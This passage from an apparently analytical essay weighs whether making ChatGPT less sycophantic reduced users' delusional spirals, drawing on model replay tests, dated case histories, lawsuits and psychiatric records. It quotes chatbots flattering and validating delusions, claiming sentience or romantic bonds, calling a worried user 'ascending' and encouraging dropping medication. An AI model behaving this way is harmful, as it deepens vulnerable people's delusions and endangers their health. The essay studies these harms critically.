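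This comes closer to the graded pattern the sycophancy account predicts than any result from the tests with simulated users. It isn't conclusive, because a company that trains carefully against flattery may also train carefully against delusions, and related models aren't independent evidence. The scores also come more from conversations about delusions and intimate relationships than from everyday advice.

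Based on the overall relationship, a model with a sycophancy score of 21% would show delusional behaviour in about 26% of replies. GPT-4 Turbo's rate is somewhat above that, and GPT-5.4's is well below it. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have learned to handle delusions better than its general sycophancy would suggest, as we would expect after targeted training.

That training seems to have worked unevenly. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions 97% less often, but implied sentience only 69% less often and expressed romantic interest 58% less often. Praise fell by just 30%. GPT-5.4 still played along at times, answering "You made me feel what it means to be the one who is reset" when one user reminded it of a promise to make it feel things.

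The reasoning of another model, Qwen3.5-397B, gives more direct evidence of role-play. The researchers found that it often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or metaphor. In one case, it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. It then told the user that travelling the world with her was the mission it had been born for. A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what produced its answer, but in this case the two match.

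### GPT-4o before the thumbs-up signal

The replays used the GPT-4o version gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which OpenAI released five months before the April 2025 update. Like the May 2024 version that Nicholls and colleagues tested, it predates the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It still showed delusional behaviour in half of its replies, so the behaviour can be frequent without that signal.

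Some of the histories may still contain the signal's effects. If the April version had called a user a prophet, and the researchers later gave that conversation to the November version, the April version's claim could influence the older model's reply. Using only histories from before 24 April 2025 would prevent this.

The result is weaker evidence against the sycophancy account as a whole. OpenAI was already training on other measures of approval and had noted that users preferred its August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Between GPT-4 Turbo and the November version, sycophancy rose from about 21% to 35.5%, and delusional behaviour from 32.3% to 50.3%. An older and broader emphasis on approval could explain both increases. The March 2025 version that most people used that summer was already unavailable through the API.

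### What longer histories do

Delusional spirals often run to thousands of messages, far more than the 20 in the main test. The researchers therefore gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation and had it answer the same user messages again. For every 100 messages added, delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points, and expressions of romance, friendship or a unique bond rose by about 6. Replies that discouraged harm became about 4 points less common. The researchers found no statistically significant change in sycophancy.

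If the trend is linear, 400 more messages would raise GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour from 15.6% to about 32%, GPT-4 Turbo's level in the short test. Even a moderate change can have serious consequences. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of relevant replies, up from 30.0%.

These results count against the idea that longer chats are dangerous only because agreement accumulates. As chats went on, each reply became more likely to contain delusional material, as the role-play account predicts, while measured sycophancy stayed roughly level. But the sycophancy measure averages different behaviours, so a drop in summarising could have hidden a rise in claims of grand significance.

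A model might also copy what the chatbot had said earlier, so the researchers adjusted for how often the earlier replies contained the behaviour they were measuring. The effect of length remained. This weakens the explanation that the model simply repeats a pattern, but the adjustment doesn't cover the user's messages, which also build up the story.

The length of a conversation may itself be the problem. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in long chats, according to Nolan. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, similarly told the New York Times that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that they have become absurd and correcting course, Longreads reports. If so, a model could get worse even without a tendency to please the user or a story to continue.

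Nicholls and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.2, which became safer when it was given more of a delusional conversation. The added messages differed between the two tests. GPT-5.2 went from no history to 50 turns in which a simulated user grew steadily more deluded, which may have made his condition obvious. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 already had up to 20 messages of a troubling conversation before earlier ones were added. A real user's earlier messages might include work, jokes and family news, which could make the same person seem less unwell.

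An experiment with the same histories could separate the effect of the story from the effect of length. Researchers could add 100 messages from the user's own spiral in one condition and 100 messages about recipes and spreadsheets in another. If only the spiral made GPT-5.4 worse, the story would be responsible. If both made it equally worse, the model's safety training would be becoming less effective as the conversation grew, regardless of topic.

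## Reports of harm over time: cases, lawsuits and health records

If less sycophancy made ChatGPT safer, fewer people should have begun delusional spirals after OpenAI changed the model. No public record shows such a fall after April, August or October 2025, or after GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026. The records are too incomplete to rule one out, because most date a case by when it became public, and many omit which model the person used.

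### Dating a case

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker living in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, the month OpenAI launched GPT-5. Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* describes a lawsuit in which his estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. His conversations with ChatGPT had turned to her in July, when GPT-4o was still the default model. His estate and his mother's sued OpenAI separately in December. A chart of lawsuits by filing date would therefore show two cases after the launch of GPT-5, although both lawsuits concern a single case that began before it.

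The delay before a lawsuit can be much longer. Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, sued on 1 July 2026 over conversations he had with GPT-4o in 2025. The model had been retired more than four months before he sued. He alleges that ChatGPT went along with his belief that he was Jesus Christ and later claimed to be divine too, according to *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions* (The Straits Times, 2026). *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), published later that month, reports a suit alleging that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who took her own life in 2025.

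To test the effect of a change of model, we need the date each spiral began. That date is often approximate, because people get into these conversations gradually and reconstruct the beginning afterwards.

### Spirals before and after the April rollback

Some delusional spirals began well before the sycophantic update of April 2025. John Jacquez, who has schizoaffective disorder, says he had been stable since 2019. Futurism's *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years* reports that his first hospital stay linked to ChatGPT came in September 2024, after he asked it for feedback on a "mathematical cosmology". He blames GPT-4o, but the version he used before that stay was at least seven months older than the April update.

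Dennis Biesma, a Dutch IT consultant, first tried ChatGPT in late 2024, according to Antena 3's *Când chatbotul devine periculos*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article. He asked it to speak as the heroine of one of his books. Within weeks the character, Eva, was telling him that his attention had made her conscious, and he later invested €100,000 in an app based on her. Some of the spirals in Moore and colleagues' logs also started with a request for role-play. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe another early case, "Allyson", a mother of two with no psychiatric history. She asked for marriage advice in March 2025 and came to believe that her true partner was an interdimensional "guardian".

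Other cases began after the rollback. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT started on 6 May. That month, Eugene Torres, an accountant in New York, began discussing with ChatGPT whether reality is a simulation. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that he followed ChatGPT's advice to give up his anti-anxiety medication and take more ketamine.

These cases show that a spiral could begin without the April update, but they don't show whether the update made spirals more common while it was live. The Straits Times' *‘I applied to be pope’* (2026), an AFP report, says that the experiences of Biesma, a Canadian named Tom Millar and many others escalated after the update. Both men went on spiralling for months after OpenAI withdrew it, so the timing isn't useful evidence that the update caused the escalation. Someone already in a spiral might also have got worse that week with any version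 of the model.

Millar's case also spans the switch to GPT-5. In April 2025 he asked ChatGPT about the speed of light, and it told him that nobody had ever thought of things that way. He wrote a nearly 400-page book on cosmology and, after Pope Francis died, used ChatGPT to apply for the papacy. When GPT-5 arrived, he was still in the spiral and found a way to return to the older model. About a month after his wife left him in September, he began to have doubts. This was roughly when OpenAI deployed the October version of GPT-5, but he remembers reading a news article at that time about another Canadian with a similar experience, so the timing alone doesn't show that the new model prompted his doubts.

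### A relapse with GPT-5

In the most informative case, the same person used both models. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, treated a 26-year-old medical professional whom they call Ms. A. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and took a prescription stimulant for the ADHD. She had never had psychosis or mania, and she understood how language models work.

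After 36 hours on call without sleep, she started using GPT-4o for various tasks, including trying to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night, she pressed ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". At first it warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness wasn't possible. It then listed traces he had left online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her that she wasn't crazy.

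Several hours later, she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions resolved on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and talked to it at length about a relationship. Her account had switched automatically to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep again during air travel. The delusion about her brother returned, along with a new belief that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She went back to hospital, restarted cariprazine and left after three days.

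Pierre and colleagues give no calendar dates, but the relapse must have come after GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025. If it came three months after the first episode, the first episode probably began in May or later and involved the GPT-4o version restored after the rollback. The relapse could have involved either the August or the October version of GPT-5.

The psychiatrists reviewed the chat logs from before the first admission and concluded that ChatGPT clearly played a part in forming the delusions. They say the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. If so, GPT-5 reinforced her delusions less, roughly as the sycophancy account predicts, but she became ill anyway. However, the case report quotes none of GPT-5's replies to her, so readers can't check how it answered.

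Four other things could explain the relapse: she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant, lost sleep and kept using the chatbot intensively. She had also had a psychotic episode before. The stimulant, lack of sleep and chatbot use had been present that time too, so GPT-4o was never the only plausible cause. Jutla, who wasn't involved in her care, thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

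The belief about her brother had formed during her conversations with GPT-4o, so it could return without GPT-5 introducing it. A register of harm would list the second episode under GPT-5, although part of the damage may date from her use of GPT-4o. For some months after any improvement to a model, people whose first episode involved the old version could relapse in this way.

### The dated cases

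The table lists these and a few other cases by when the spiral began. "Probably GPT-4o" means GPT-4o was the default model at the time.

| Person | Spiral began | Chatbot | Relation to the changes of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Jacquez | By September 2024 | GPT-4o | Before the April update |
| Dennis Biesma | Late 2024 or early 2025 | ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o | Before the April update |
| "Allyson" | March 2025 | ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o | Before the April update |
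| Florida man, 35, in love with an AI persona | By April 2025 | ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o | Before or during the April update |
| Tom Millar | April 2025 | GPT-4o; went back to it after GPT-5 arrived | Before or during the April update |
| Allan Brooks | 6 May 2025 | GPT-4o | After the April rollback |
| Eugene Torres | May 2025 | ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o | After the April rollback |
| Ms. A, first episode | Probably May 2025 or later | GPT-4o | Probably after the April rollback |
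| Jacob Irwin | By July 2025 | ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o | Before GPT-5; otherwise unclear |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | By July 2025 | ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o | Before GPT-5; otherwise unclear |
| Michael Lines | 2025 | GPT-4o | Unclear |
| Alabama woman | By 2025 | ChatGPT, version unclear | Unclear |
| Ms. A, relapse | After 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | On GPT-5 |
| "Jim" | Undated | Grok | Another company's chatbot |

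Transformer reports that police shot a Florida man dead in April 2025 after he came to believe that OpenAI had killed his AI lover, "Juliet". It also describes Irwin, who had asked ChatGPT to test his theories about faster-than-light travel. When he said his mother feared he was spiralling, ChatGPT replied that he was "ascending". The Pulitzer Center reports that "Jim" had been addicted to heroin in his twenties but had never had psychosis or mania before he talked to Grok.

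Only one episode in the table is known to have begun with GPT-5, and it was a relapse. We would expect few such cases by now even if GPT-5 were as dangerous as GPT-4o, so the low count is weak evidence that the less sycophantic model is safer.

### Reporting delay

Recent spirals are under-represented in any list of cases because people need time to recover, realise that a chatbot was involved and find a journalist, doctor or lawyer. Suppose that 100 spirals begin every month, and that 20 of them become public within three months and 80 within a year. At the end of September 2026, a researcher would know of about 80 spirals that began in September 2025 but only about 20 that began in June 2026. The number of new spirals would appear to have fallen by 75%, even though it had stayed at 100 a month.

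The standard remedy is to compare cases at the same age. The researcher could count only the spirals that became public within three months of starting, and would find 20 from each month. This works only if the delay before people report stays the same over time, and publicity shortens it.

A Danish student's case shows that reports of harm can be delayed even when the patient is treated in a hospital. He developed delusions about the American tariffs of April 2025 during weeks of intense conversation with ChatGPT. When he arrived at the hospital, he mentioned that some of his ideas had come up in those chats, but the staff didn't pursue it. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article about American cases and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the chat log only after that. The psychiatrists published their report in August 2026.

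### Lawsuits and news stories

The number of lawsuits has grown since OpenAI introduced GPT-5. Jutla and colleagues mention seven filed against OpenAI in November 2025 alone, alleging psychosis, emotional dependency or suicide. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often spirals begin, partly because suits cover different kinds of harm. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes one based on the claim that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on his treatment.

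Lawyers also have a reason to prefer clients who used GPT-4o. OpenAI publicly admitted that its April update was too sycophantic, which helps a plaintiff who argues that the product was defective. Someone harmed by GPT-5 would have to make that argument about a model that OpenAI trained to be less sycophantic. GPT-5 cases may therefore be scarce in court because they are harder to bring. The complaints were also untested allegations when filed.

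News stories have a similar bias towards dramatic cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, by Chung, Bernier and Hudon, reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases. Of these articles, 51 concerned ChatGPT. Among the 61 articles with enough information, 35 described a death by suicide, but only one cited police or medical documentation. More than half relied on chat logs or screenshots. The review counts articles, so a death covered by several newspapers weighs more than a hospital stay covered by only one.

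Chung and colleagues found the articles mainly through Google News and read only the first 100 results for each search. That is reasonable for studying how the press describes such cases, but a count by month would mostly show when editors were interested in the subject.

### Publicity in the week of the switch

Publicity is a particular problem for the August test because two major news stories appeared as OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Pierre and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal article on delusional spirals from 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 launched, and the New York Times investigation of Brooks from 8 August.

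The coverage could have both raised and lowered the figures. It would have prompted people to report older spirals, which raises any count by publication date. It may also have prevented some spirals and helped end others, as it seems to have done with Millar's. If the number of new spirals did fall that autumn, the coverage might be part of the reason. Complaints to regulators also depend on coverage, since people rarely complain about a kind of harm they have never heard of.

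### The Human Line Project's total

The Human Line Project, the support group that helped Moore and colleagues collect chat logs, has the longest list of cases. Etienne Brisson, a former business coach from Quebec, founded it after a relative's spiral. It had collected almost 300 cases by late 2025. By June 2026 it had almost 450 stories from 31 countries, most about ChatGPT, according to *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

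The Straits Times figure of 300 in May 2026 was the number of members in the support group, so treating the two figures as one series would wrongly suggest a 50% jump in a month. A running total can't fall, so what matters is how quickly it grows. It grew by about 150 from late 2025 to June 2026, or about 75 a quarter. Neither article says how many of those spirals began in that period or which version of ChatGPT was involved.

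Brisson told AFP that new cases were still emerging despite OpenAI's changes. This suggests that the changes didn't end the problem, though they could still have reduced it a lot. OpenAI had attributed a 65 to 80% fall in undesired mental-health responses to its October update. The same AFP report credits that fall to the August release of GPT-5, but OpenAI's figure is not evidence that the August release helped.

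The project may have enough cases to detect a sizeable fall, but it would need to know when each one began. Suppose 75 of its spirals began in the three months before GPT-5 and 50 in the three months after, with the number of ChatGPT users constant. That drop of one third would be just large enough to distinguish from chance, while a drop of a quarter, from 75 to 56, would be too small. The sycophancy account predicts a fall of more than one third for August, because GPT-5's sycophancy scores were about two thirds lower than GPT-4o's. The test isn't possible because the start dates are missing and the delay in reporting is uneven, which can distort the count far more than chance does.

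### More users, more cases

The number of people using ChatGPT was not constant. Weekly users rose from about 500 million in March 2025 to about 800 million in October. If three in every million began a spiral each month, there would be 1,500 new cases in March. If the risk then fell by a third, to two in a million, there would be 1,600 in October:

(800 ÷ 500) × (2 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.07

The number of cases would rise by about 7% even though the risk to each user had fallen by a third. The risk would have to fall by 37.5% for the number of cases to stay level. Anyone who looks only at the number of cases could therefore miss a substantial improvement.

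Dividing cases by weekly users assumes that new users faced the same risk as existing ones. If the new users mostly asked for recipes and seldom talked for hours, cases would grow more slowly than users. The rate would then fall even if GPT-5 were no safer than the model it replaced, making GPT-5 look safer than it was.

By OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o on a given day before the company retired it in February 2026. Even if their risk was 20 times that of everyone else, they would account for only about 2% of new cases. A 2% drop would be too small to detect in any public count, so continued reports of spirals after February provide almost no evidence about whether GPT-4o was dangerous.

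### Health records

Medical records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on journalists or lawyers. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University Hospital searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed the mental health of 38 patients. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

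The search covered September 2022 to 12 June 2025, ending eight weeks before GPT-5 came out. It includes about six weeks after the April rollback, but too few cases to test the rollback's effect. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of the 38 patients, an average of one every three months. Even if the rate had risen to five times that average by spring 2025, the search would have found only about 2.4 such cases in those six weeks on average, with about a 9% chance of finding none. So even if chatbot-related delusions had stopped completely after the rollback, the study might not have shown it.

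Notes mentioning chatbots became more common over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, told Neuroscience News that part of the increase probably reflects greater awareness among the staff who write them. He also thinks the study found only a small share of the cases. Repeating the search for the months since June 2025 would cover the switch to GPT-5, but staff awareness has probably kept rising, which could hide a fall in cases.

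Emergency-department figures depend less on what staff know about chatbots. At the end of Transformer's article, someone who appears to be a reader says that mental-health visits in the US have stayed flat, and argues that people who would have become ill anyway are now doing so while talking to AI. The remark links to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention but gives no numbers.

We would see a flat line if chatbots caused no psychosis, but also if they caused a modest amount. If a country had 10,000 mental-health emergencies a week and chatbots caused 100 of them, making chatbots perfectly safe would reduce the total by 1%, a change that holidays and the weather could easily hide. The same data couldn't have shown such a small rise when GPT-4o came out, so they can't show a fall after it was withdrawn. At most, they are evidence against claims that chatbots have caused an enormous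 amount of new illness.

Individual case reports contain more medical detail but often omit the information needed to compare models. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, hallucinations, total insomnia and a low fever. Her parents found thousands of messages from the previous three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The abstract identifies it only as an AI chatbot. In another British report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, Pierre says that troubling cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental-health problems, but that they can occur in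 others who talk to chatbots for hours on end, often without sleeping or eating.

### Other chatbots as a comparison

Users of other companies' chatbots could serve as the missing comparison group for the changes to ChatGPT, because publicity, reporting delays and growing medical awareness also affect reports of harm among them. If ChatGPT's share of new delusional spirals fell after August 2025, even adjusting for changes in each chatbot's share of users, those influences would be unlikely to explain the drop.

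Brisson told AFP in May 2026 that more people had recently been spiralling with Grok, a hint that some of the harm may have shifted there from ChatGPT. He gave no numbers, and changes to Grok or growth in its number of users could also explain the rise. Some people may have left ChatGPT when it stopped agreeing with them, which would move the harm to Grok without reducing it.

The Human Line Project is the outside group best placed to make this comparison because it has stories about all the major chatbots. For each story, it would need to record the month the spiral began, the model and the date of the report. Its volunteers could often get the first two from the chat logs. For now, chatbots probably harm some people but nobody can measure how many, much as a National Academy of Medicine panel described the situation, according to MINT Research's *Alignment Failures and Control* (2026).
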